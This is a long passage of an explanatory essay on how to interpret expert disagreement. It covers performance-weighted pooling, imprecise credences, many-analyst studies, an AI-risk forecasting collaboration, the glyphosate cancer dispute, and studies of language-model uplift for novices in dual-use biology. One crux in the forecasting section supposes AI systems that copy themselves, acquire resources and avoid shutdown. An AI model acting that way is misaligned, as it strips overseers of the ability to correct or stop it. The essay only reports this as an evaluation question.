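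A second score, for information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine into one that determines each expert's weight. The organizer multiplies the scores and can give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold. Since calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands and information scores usually differ much less, an overconfident expert can't make up for her errors with narrow ranges. The group's answer is a linear pool of the experts' probability distributions, using these weights.

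### Does weighting by performance work?

Experts seem to need testing, since fewer than a third of those in 33 applications of the Classical Model from 2006 to early 2015 were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation*. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that performance weights beat equal weights on the calibration questions in all but one of the 33 applications. But this comparison favours performance weights, because it scores them on the same answers used to set them.

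A fair test would use the quantities that each study set out to estimate, but researchers rarely learn their true values. They therefore set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be about 0.001.

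This advantage came from narrower distributions. On the test questions, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights, but their statistical accuracy score was only about 75% as high. Performance weights still did better on the combined score, but a regulator who mainly wants to avoid false confidence might prefer equal weights. In a separate study of whether Asian carp would become established in Lake Erie, *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* found that performance weighting did somewhat worse on new questions than on those used to set the weights, but still better than equal weighting.

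Researchers disagree about how to split the questions between setting the weights and testing them. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, discusses several attempts made after a large database of studies was published in 2008. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against them, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the weights are then tested on that question. With larger splits, using few questions to set the weights leaves too few to separate good experts from bad ones, while using most of them leaves few for the test. Cooke has no doubt about the outcome. In Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, he says the ratios from 62 studies "speak for themselves". He developed the performance-weighting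 method, though, and took part in much of the research that supports it.

How the chair combines estimates may matter more than the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed answers from 530 experts to 580 calibration questions. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, averaging their whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median of the result improved predictions by 46%. Adding performance weights, which require testing the experts, raised the improvement to 65%.

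Hanea and Nane call the Classical Model fairly demanding. It also depends on finding questions that resemble the one at issue. An organizer can ask engineers about failure rates that a manufacturer has already measured, but engineers who answer those questions well may not be as good at judging a rare danger in a new kind of system.

### Reporting a range

The chair could also decline to choose a single figure. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that when experts disagree, no compromise is uniquely rational, so a group should keep open every weighted average of their opinions until further inquiry resolves the conflict. Ruth and Karl's panel would then report an imprecise credence of "1% to 20%".

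Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana proved that this rule is externally Bayesian. After the test result with a likelihood ratio of 10, the panel's range is 9% to 71% whether the experts' opinions are combined before or after updating. This is because updating a weighted average of the opinions gives an average of the updated opinions with different weights, and the range already includes every weighting. The rule also has eventwise independence and preserves unanimity, so reporting a range avoids the earlier impossibility result.

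A set that includes the averages between the experts' credences does not always preserve independence, since the two component faults are dependent under some of those averages. Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler have defended keeping only the experts' own credences. Ruth and Karl each consider the faults independent, so the faults are independent under every member of this smaller set. Elkin and Pettigrew find that this set meets every requirement on their list, but it does so by leaving the disagreement unresolved.

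Either set can also give one extreme opinion too much influence. If 99 experts say 1% and one says 99%, the range is 1% to 99%, while the equal-weight linear pool is only about 2%. A dishonest expert could exploit this by reporting an extreme credence, and Elkin and Pettigrew concede that neither version offers a way to give such an expert less weight. The chair also can't yet compare ranges with single figures, as she can compare linear and geometric pools, because no satisfactory measure of a range's accuracy exists. Choosing an action from a range is another problem.

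Levi distinguished two meanings of a range. It may be a rough measurement of a precise credence, as when someone can give her credence only to one decimal place, or it may fully describe an opinion that no single number could represent. Levi called the second kind indeterminate, and his proposal for groups uses ranges of this kind. A minister who reads "1% to 20%" needs to know which kind it is, because questioning the panel more carefully could narrow only the first.

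New evidence can also widen a range whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. In the earlier coin example, two experts had credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in a claim, and both gave 1/2 to a match between the claim and a fair coin (heads and true, or tails and false). Once they saw the toss, one expert's credence in a match moved to 0.1 and the other's to 0.9. If they were a panel, its range for a match would widen from the single point 1/2 to everything from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever way the coin landed.

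Some philosophers, including Roger White, see dilation as a reason to reject imprecise credences. The panel knows before the toss that looking at the coin will replace a precise credence with a very wide range, so it could apparently be better informed by not looking, which can't happen with a single Bayesian credence.

In the panel's case, though, the wide range comes from a disagreement about the claim that existed before the toss. The precise 1/2 reflected only the members' shared knowledge that the coin was fair. Once the coin had landed, whether there was a match depended only on the claim. A linear or geometric pool with equal weights would have given a match a probability of 1/2 both before and after the toss, so the minister would not have learned that one expert now thought a match very unlikely and the other very likely.

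## What studies of real experts show

In the examples so far, Ruth and Karl had credences chosen to suit the argument. Real experts rarely write theirs down, which makes it hard to tell why they disagree. Researchers have tried to find out mainly by giving many teams the same data and question, or by asking people on opposite sides of a dispute to investigate it together.

### Many teams with one dataset

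In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios (the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player divided by the odds for a light-skinned one) ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If light-skinned players received 10 red cards in every 1,000 appearances, the lowest estimate would mean about 9 for dark-skinned players, the median about 13 and the highest about 29.

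Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed about significance 44% of the time. That figure overstates the conflict, because a team that just misses significance may have almost the same estimate as one that just reaches it. No team found a significant effect in the other direction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

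The study is especially useful because the analysts stated at several stages how large an effect they expected. Neither these expectations nor the analysts' expertise explained the variation in their results. The teams also rated each other's methods without seeing the results. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 things about the many analysts one data set paper* (2018), a blog post, reports that the best-rated analyses had a median odds ratio of 1.31 and the lower-rated ones 1.28. Teams with experience of teaching or publishing on statistical methods had a median of 1.39, compared with 1.30 for the rest.

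The teams used 21 combinations of covariates, which are the other facts an analysis takes into account, such as a player's position. They also chose different kinds of statistical model, and logistic models tended to give larger effects than linear ones.

In Bayesian terms, a team's estimate is closer to a likelihood than to a posterior, because it summarizes what the data show. An analyst's prior should therefore have little influence on it, and here it apparently had little. If the analysts had mainly been looking for the answer they wanted, those who expected biased referees should have found more bias. The results fit better with a difference in background assumptions. Choosing covariates requires a view about how red cards come about, and two analysts can differ on that while agreeing about referees. Disagreement arises in the same way in the simulation where everyone accepts the data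 but expects different rates. However, no such model predicted a range from 0.89 to 2.93. The evidence against an effect of prior belief is also limited, because with 29 teams a correlation weaker than about 0.37 would not normally be statistically significant, and a modest influence could have gone unnoticed.

Brain imaging involves many more choices between the raw data and the answer. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes the dataset from the best-known study of this kind, in which Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues scanned 108 people during a task about decisions under risk. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* explains that 70 teams then used the scans to answer nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to some feature of the task.

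*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, reports that 84% of teams answered yes for one hypothesis and as few as 6% for others. For five of the nine hypotheses, the share was between about a fifth and just over a third. On the most divided question, where 37% said yes, two randomly chosen teams would have disagreed 47% of the time. The commentary attributes the disagreement partly to the yes-or-no format. It also suggests that researchers may have read the brain maps in favour of hypotheses they already liked. Testing this would require comparing each team's answers with its prior expectations, as Silberzahn and colleagues did in their own study.

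Combining the 70 answers is difficult because all the teams analysed the same 108 people. Treating their results as 70 separate experiments would count the same evidence 70 times, a problem that also came up with Upco. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis* addresses this problem and assumes that every team's procedure was correct. This assumption is permissivist about methods and rules out the possibility that some teams made mistakes.

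Skill seems to have mattered more in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a 2025 study of a technique that measures brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Of 223 researchers who registered, 102 submitted results, in 38 analyses. At least 80% of the analyses agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the group of people tested. Earlier research gave clear answers on three of the seven. The expected answer was yes for two of these, as 81% and 58% of the analyses found, and no for the third, as 80% found. The researchers who dropped out might have agreed less.

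The sociologist Nate Breznau and colleagues ran a similar study in which the teams tested a hypothesis about immigration. Breznau and Rinke (2023) explain in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not looking for the best possible test. They agree with their critic, Engzell, that researchers need to specify hypotheses carefully.

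A loosely worded hypothesis can produce different answers even if nobody disagrees. Two teams may interpret it differently and both be right, like Ruth and Karl when they used "dangerous" in different senses. An organizer could check for this by having each team write down, before it sees the data, exactly which quantity it intends to estimate. If teams that named the same quantity still get different answers, the differences come from how they analysed the data. A regulator who commissions only one analysis of a safety test cannot find out how large such differences would be.

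### Opponents who design a test together

Analysts in these studies work separately and may not care about the answer. In an adversarial collaboration, people who have publicly taken opposite sides agree in advance on a test and on which results should move each side towards the other's view.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar in the last group objected that "Scientists’ priors are not relevant for science!" Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. More often, they learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, and replaced the disputed claim with narrower ones they could agree on. These percentages may be too favourable, since everyone interviewed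 had completed a project. They also rely on what scholars said about their beliefs afterwards, rather than on a comparison of their credences before and after.

Even a well-designed test may change the views of a theory's supporters less than outsiders expect. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains why in its discussion of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness. Such a project needs a prediction from every theory for each experiment, but an experiment may test one theory much more directly than the others. Supporters of the other theories then have to add auxiliary hypotheses to get a prediction, and they may have little confidence in that prediction.

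Suppose Karl gives such a theory a credence of 80%. If the theory and an auxiliary hypothesis are both true, a certain brain signal will appear with probability 0.95. Otherwise it will appear with probability 0.5. The signal doesn't appear. Karl's credence in the theory should fall to 43% if he was 90% sure of the auxiliary hypothesis, but only to 69% if he was 50% sure. An observer might mistake the smaller change for stubbornness. To check whether it was justified, the organizers would need to record Karl's confidence in the auxiliary hypothesis before the experiment, because afterwards he has a motive to say that he always doubted it.

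### Forecasters and AI researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, collected much more of this information in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The paper defines this as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

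FRI chose the participants because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term prediction, and two were experts in a relevant field. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

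| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the highest forecast among the sceptics was still below the lowest among the concerned participants. Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4.

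The agreement theorems describe these participants badly. Each camp knew the other's forecasts and reasons for weeks, but the forecasts hardly moved. The participants did not follow the equal weight view either, since splitting the difference would have moved both medians to about 13%. Misunderstanding does not obviously explain the disagreement, because when FRI asked participants for the best arguments on each side, each camp described the other's arguments much as the other camp did. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

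To find out what would change the participants' minds, FRI looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose a few for forecasts that took about an hour each. Every participant estimated how likely the event in a question was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated how likely the participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

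One of the best cruxes for bringing the camps together was whether METR, or a similar organization that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The conditional forecasts also imply likelihood ratios, which show how each camp would read the same event:

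| Event by 2030 | Concerned: 25% becomes | Likelihood ratio | Sceptics: 0.1% becomes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reports the capabilities described above | 25% | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI safe | 2% | 0.06 | 0.1% | 1 |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 |
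| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1.2 | 1% | 10 |

These ratios are rough, because they compare medians that may come from different people, and most of the forecasts took only ten minutes. But the differences are large. The METR finding would have been strong evidence of danger for the median sceptic and no evidence for the median concerned participant, who already expected AI systems to develop such abilities eventually. A theoretical solution would have greatly reassured the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' views. So the two camps differed in how they would interpret future evidence as well as in their starting points.

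The 5% figure also depends on how one measures the gap. If METR made the finding, the medians would still be 24 percentage points apart, almost as far as before. But the ratio of the concerned camp's odds to the sceptics' would fall from about 330 to about 33. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by logarithmic scores partly because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

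Answering a single question can sometimes remove most of a large disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that this is unlikely, since otherwise people would already disagree less, and that may be true of AI risk. But in an example from the full report, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, though both think extinction has a 90% probability if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and a probability below 1% if it doesn't. They differ only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so by 2030 they will nearly agree. FRI's participants also disagreed about how likely the crux events were, with medians of 1% and 25% for the METR finding, but unlike Alice and Bob, they would have gone on disagreeing after learning whether the events had happened.

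For each camp, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would infer that their trusted colleagues had learned something new. Bayesian models treat a peer's opinion this way, although deference to one's own group would produce the same result. The sceptics' ratio of 1 for the safety researchers does not confirm the models in which people ignore colleagues whose views are far from their own, because the question was about researchers becoming less worried, and the sceptics already put the risk at only 0.1%, which left them little room to go lower. It would have been fairer to ask how the sceptics would respond if those researchers became more worried.

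The camps were much closer on the next thousand years as a whole. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm at some point in that time, including large losses of population or well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Yet the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing, and questions ending in 2030 could do little to settle it.

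All these forecasts date from when GPT-4 was new, so they are a poor guide to what either camp believes in late 2026. The team published a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Most of the questions remain open until 2030.

### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

FRI needed two months of its participants' time to find out where they disagreed. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, look for the same thing in recorded interviews. Their material is the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They break each guest's argument into five kinds of premise:

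- factual premises, about what is or was the case;
- forecasts, about what will happen;
- causal premises, about what brings something about;
- definitional premises, about what a term covers;
- evaluative premises, about what is good or bad.

They then compare optimists with pessimists and mark each point where the reasoning diverges. A divergence counts as a root if it does not follow from another one. For example, of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, LeCun thinks that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system. One root of their disagreement is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other divergences follow from it. Another root is a causal question about whether a large number of good AI systems could make a catastrophic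 failure recoverable. LeCun and Yampolskiy do not differ in their values here, since both regard extinction as unacceptable.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered existential risk and jobs. The shares below come from the September 2026 revision, which added the effect of AI on human relationships. The figure in brackets is each type's share of all premises, which is also its expected share of divergences if premises of every type were equally likely to cause disagreement. Definitional premises make up the rest.

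| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

On existential risk and jobs, guests disagreed mostly about causes and the future, and less often than expected about facts or values. On relationships, values seem to matter more, but that debate contained only 65 conclusions and the difference from the expected share is not statistically significant. About three quarters of the opposing pairs in that debate did not directly contradict each other, which means that much of the apparent conflict was between people making different claims.

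Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, did the coding independently at each stage, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared and merged their answers. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Koçak and others, in which language models identified the source of a conflict nearly as well as people did but attributed too many conflicts to causal beliefs. The same bias here would inflate the share of causal beliefs, the one category above its expected share in all three debates. Comparisons between debates are safer, because a constant bias would affect each debate similarly.

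The finding about values also rests on the models' guesses, because speakers often leave their values unstated. The models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises by assuming that each speaker was being coherent. Truong and colleagues defend their result by pointing out that FRI's participants had two months to raise hidden moral differences and still disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. This comparison is fair but limited, since Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned camp put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for prediction. None of the five kinds of premise clearly covers this disagreement about what counts as good evidence.

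Truong and colleagues expect disagreements about forecasts to shrink as evidence accumulates, but FRI's results suggest this could take a long time. Counting divergences cannot show which ones matter, because two speakers can disagree about a premise that has little effect on either one's conclusion. The method is better for finding possible cruxes than for confirming them. To confirm one, somebody has to ask the speakers how much their conclusions would change if they were wrong about the premise.

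### Telling priors, readings and failures to update apart

To find out why an expert still disagrees after seeing a result, a researcher needs the expert's credence before and after the result, and the likelihood ratio the expert assigned to it in advance. Few studies of professionals record all of these. Silberzahn and colleagues recorded analysts' expectations and their readings of the data, which is enough to show that people can read the same data differently for reasons other than their priors. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* relies on scholars' memories of how their beliefs changed. The podcast study records reasons but no credences, so it can't show whether a guest updated correctly from an unusual prior or ignored the evidence.

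FRI has the first two figures in writing for each participant, and the third will become available as its questions are settled. Suppose METR reports the dangerous capabilities in 2029. A sceptic who started at 0.1% and said that such a report would take him to 1% should then be near 1%. If he is, he has updated as he said he would, and his remaining disagreement with the concerned camp reflects his prior and his reading of other evidence. If he is still at 0.1%, he should explain why, and he may have a good reason. Other news since 2023 may have reassured him, or he may think the report meets the wording of the question but doesn't show what he had imagined. Rosenberg and colleagues warn about this second possibility, because a person who expects AI to be harmless will tend to picture a harmless way for the event to happen.

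Even complete records of this kind would not settle whether the sceptics and the concerned had different priors or gave different weight to parts of the same historical evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. To decide between the two descriptions, a researcher would need to know what the participants believed before they first considered the arguments about AI, which for most of them was years before anyone asked for a numerical estimate.

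## When two evaluations measure different things

Two evaluations that seem to conflict can both be right if they answer different questions, as Ruth and Karl did when they used "dangerous" in two senses. To check, readers can write each conclusion as a full sentence that states what the evaluators examined, under what conditions, and what they measured, and then ask whether both sentences could be true. If not, the evaluators do disagree, and the next step is to find out whether they saw different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently.

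### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, best known under the brand name Roundup, is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

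The common explanation, which Lincoln Daily News reported at the time, is that IARC assessed hazard and EFSA assessed risk. A hazard assessment determines whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while a risk assessment estimates how likely it is to do so at the exposures people have. IARC (2015) describes its result as a hazard classification, and the panel's chair, Aaron Blair, told reporters that IARC does not try to find out how common harmful exposures are, according to the radio station WAER (2015). Australia's pesticide regulator, APVMA, concludes in *What is the IARC?* that IARC's hazard assessments are not directly comparable with regulators' risk assessments.

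This explanation works for some pairs of conclusions. In 2016 a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer, although the meeting could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice. This finding is compatible with IARC's view that glyphosate probably can cause cancer in some circumstances.

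EFSA's conclusion is harder to reconcile with IARC's because it is also about hazard. EFSA's announcement, *Glyphosate*, called the substance "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard". Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who worked on the European assessment, explain in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017) that regulators identify hazards first and consider exposure afterwards. Since a hazard is a property of the substance, they would expect every evaluation to find the same one. They also compared the two systems on 53 pesticides that both had classified. The classifications matched for about half, Europe was stricter on 14, and IARC was stricter on 11. If ignoring exposure made IARC stricter, it should have been stricter on most of them.

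The two assessments differed in several other ways:

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it, taken together | Glyphosate itself; regulators assess each product separately |
| Human studies | "Limited" evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer | "Very limited" evidence, from the same studies |
| Animal studies | Seven, six of them industry studies that IARC knew through regulators' published reports | The original industry reports, including five valid studies that IARC did not have |
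| Tumours in animals | Some became more common as the dose rose, which is "sufficient" evidence | No single dose group differed significantly from untreated animals, so no evidence |
| Damage to DNA | "Strong" evidence | Unlikely |

The difference in substance can explain only part of the conflict. Farmers use commercial products, so studies of farmers can't separate the effects of glyphosate from those of the other ingredients. If another ingredient caused the cancers, IARC could be right about the products and EFSA about glyphosate. But IARC also found "sufficient" evidence of cancer in animals given pure glyphosate, and EFSA found none, so they also disagree about glyphosate itself.

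EFSA named the extra studies as one reason for its different conclusion. To test such an explanation, an observer can ask what each side would conclude from the other's evidence. Portier, Armstrong and colleagues did roughly this in 2016 in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, a defence of IARC by more than 90 scientists. They found that several of the unpublished mouse studies also reported tumours that increased with dose. If they are right, IARC's method would have led to the same conclusion with EFSA's larger set of studies, so the extra animal studies do not explain the conflict over tumours. The unpublished studies may explain more of the conflict over DNA damage. The German institute that drafted the European assessment considered those studies overwhelmingly negative, but the data were confidential, so outside scientists could not check.

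The dispute over tumours is partly about which statistical test to use. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and find 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours. A trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, gives a *p*-value below 0.05. A pairwise test, which compares one dose group with the untreated mice, gives 0.12 even for the high dose. Two assessors can therefore disagree about whether the same data show a statistically significant effect.

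Portier and colleagues prefer trend tests because these tests are better at detecting rare tumours, and they point out that the guidelines cited in the European assessment recommend them. EFSA's experts also argued, among other things, that results were inconsistent between studies and that tumour rates stayed within the range seen in untreated animals in earlier experiments. Portier and colleagues reply that only one of the mouse studies used the same strain as those earlier animals, and that it came more than ten years later. But EFSA's concern about consistency has some merit, because trend tests on dozens of tumour types should produce a few significant results by chance.

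IARC and EFSA also weighed the same human evidence differently. IARC relied mainly on case-control studies, which ask people with and without cancer about their past exposure. EFSA gave more weight to a study that followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators. Those who used glyphosate had 1.1 times the usual rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9. Portier and colleagues object that the study included only 92 cases, compared with 650 in a pooled case-control analysis, and followed people for a median of only 6.7 years. On the usual approximation, its result favours no effect over a 50% increase in risk by only about 2 to 1. An assessor could reasonably say that the study showed no link, even though it is weak evidence against one.

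### Reassessments since 2015

Later assessments support the view that the conflict is partly real, because a body that assesses only hazard has disagreed with IARC for years. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which leaves risk to EFSA, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. In June 2025 researchers led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported more tumours in an experiment on 1,020 rats exposed to glyphosate or products containing it. According to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*, ECHA's committee has since concluded that this experiment does not justify a new classification, and EFSA has yet to assess what it means for risk.

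Evidence on people remains mixed. FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) describes a large American government study of agricultural workers, published in 2017, that found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In November 2026, however, scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released three papers. According to Il Fatto Alimentare's *Glifosato e tumori*, their review of the human studies found a positive association with cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, which they rated as "some evidence" for non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* reports that they concluded glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. The papers have not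 yet been peer-reviewed.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is also revising its glyphosate assessment. In 2017 it found no risks of concern from food, drinking water or home use (National Law Review, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, 2026). A court threw out the human health part of its assessment in 2022 (GeekWeek, *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi*). The new version, due around the end of 2026, will also cover commercial products and exposure at work (National Law Review, *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review*, 2026). That brings the EPA's question closer to IARC's. If its answer changes, readers will need to check whether the EPA reinterpreted the evidence or only widened the question.

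### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 seem to conflict about whether language models help novices do biology that could be misused. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use language models and others only the internet. The novices with models did better on seven of eight sets of tasks. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

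Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models during eight weeks of work in a physical laboratory. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

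Models could greatly improve novices' answers on a computer without making them much more likely to finish laboratory work, so both findings could be true. A difference in the models is unlikely to be the reason, because participants in both studies used models from the same period, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A Bayesian network shows how the results could fit together:

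language model → usable knowledge → test accuracy

language model → usable knowledge → laboratory success ← hands-on skill, time

Test accuracy and laboratory success share a cause, but neither causes the other. Suppose a novice succeeds in the laboratory only if she finds out what to do and then does it. Her chance of success is the chance that she finds out multiplied by the chance that she carries it out once she has. If 70% of the novices with only the internet eventually find out what to do, and 9.4% of those carry it out, 6.6% will succeed. A model that supplied the missing knowledge to everyone else could raise that to 9.4%, only 1.4 times as high. On the computer tasks, novices without models were right about 5% of the time, which left far more room to improve.

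Both studies contain some evidence for this explanation. Models helped Zhang's novices on every set of tasks except one, for which all the novices had received the key scientific paper. On that set, the average score was 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them. In Hong's laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. But the models also failed to supply some of the knowledge people needed. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and the novices who used them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Giving the laboratory participants a written test as well would show whether the models had improved their knowledge, and whether those who knew more did better in the laboratory.

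### What the laboratory result rules out

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in their main outcome, but their data don't rule one out. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a large harm to a large benefit.

Likelihood ratios show more precisely how strongly the result favours one effect size over another. Suppose the success rate without models is exactly 6.6%. If models have no effect, the rate with them is also 6.6%, and if they multiply the success rate by 1.4, it is 9.2%. The four successes are 1.4⁴, or 3.8, times as probable under the higher rate. The 73 failures are (0.9342/0.9079)⁷³, or about 8, times as probable under the lower one. Dividing 8 by 3.8 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in favour of no effect. The same calculation for a fourfold effect gives a ratio of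 about 130,000 in favour of no effect.

These figures assume that the rate without models is known, when it comes from only five successes. A fairer comparison gives each hypothesis whichever underlying rate best fits the results of both groups:

| Effect of models on success | Odds favouring no effect, rate without models fixed at 6.6% | Odds favouring no effect, each hypothesis given its best-fitting rate |
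|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2.25 times | 33 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 4 times | About 130,000 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

If models quadruple the success rate, the best-fitting rate without them is 2.3%, and the group without models was lucky to have five successes. Someone who initially thought no effect and a fourfold effect were equally likely should now give the fourfold effect a probability of about 5%. If they were instead undecided between no effect and a 1.4-fold effect, they should still give the 1.4-fold effect about 42%.

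The middle row shows the effect forecasters had expected. Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, which is 2.25 times as high. At those rates, about 9 people without models and 21 with them would have succeeded. The forecasters should therefore conclude that the work was much harder than they had thought. They have less reason to change their estimate of how much models help, since the result counts against a 2.25-fold effect by only 3.4 to 1.

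Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, people with models were more likely to reach the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five laboratory tasks and estimated that models would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their analysis let the effect vary from task to task while using each task to inform the estimates for the others. These estimates concern models from mid-2025, so they could be too low for models from late 2026.

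### An AI judge that agrees with itself

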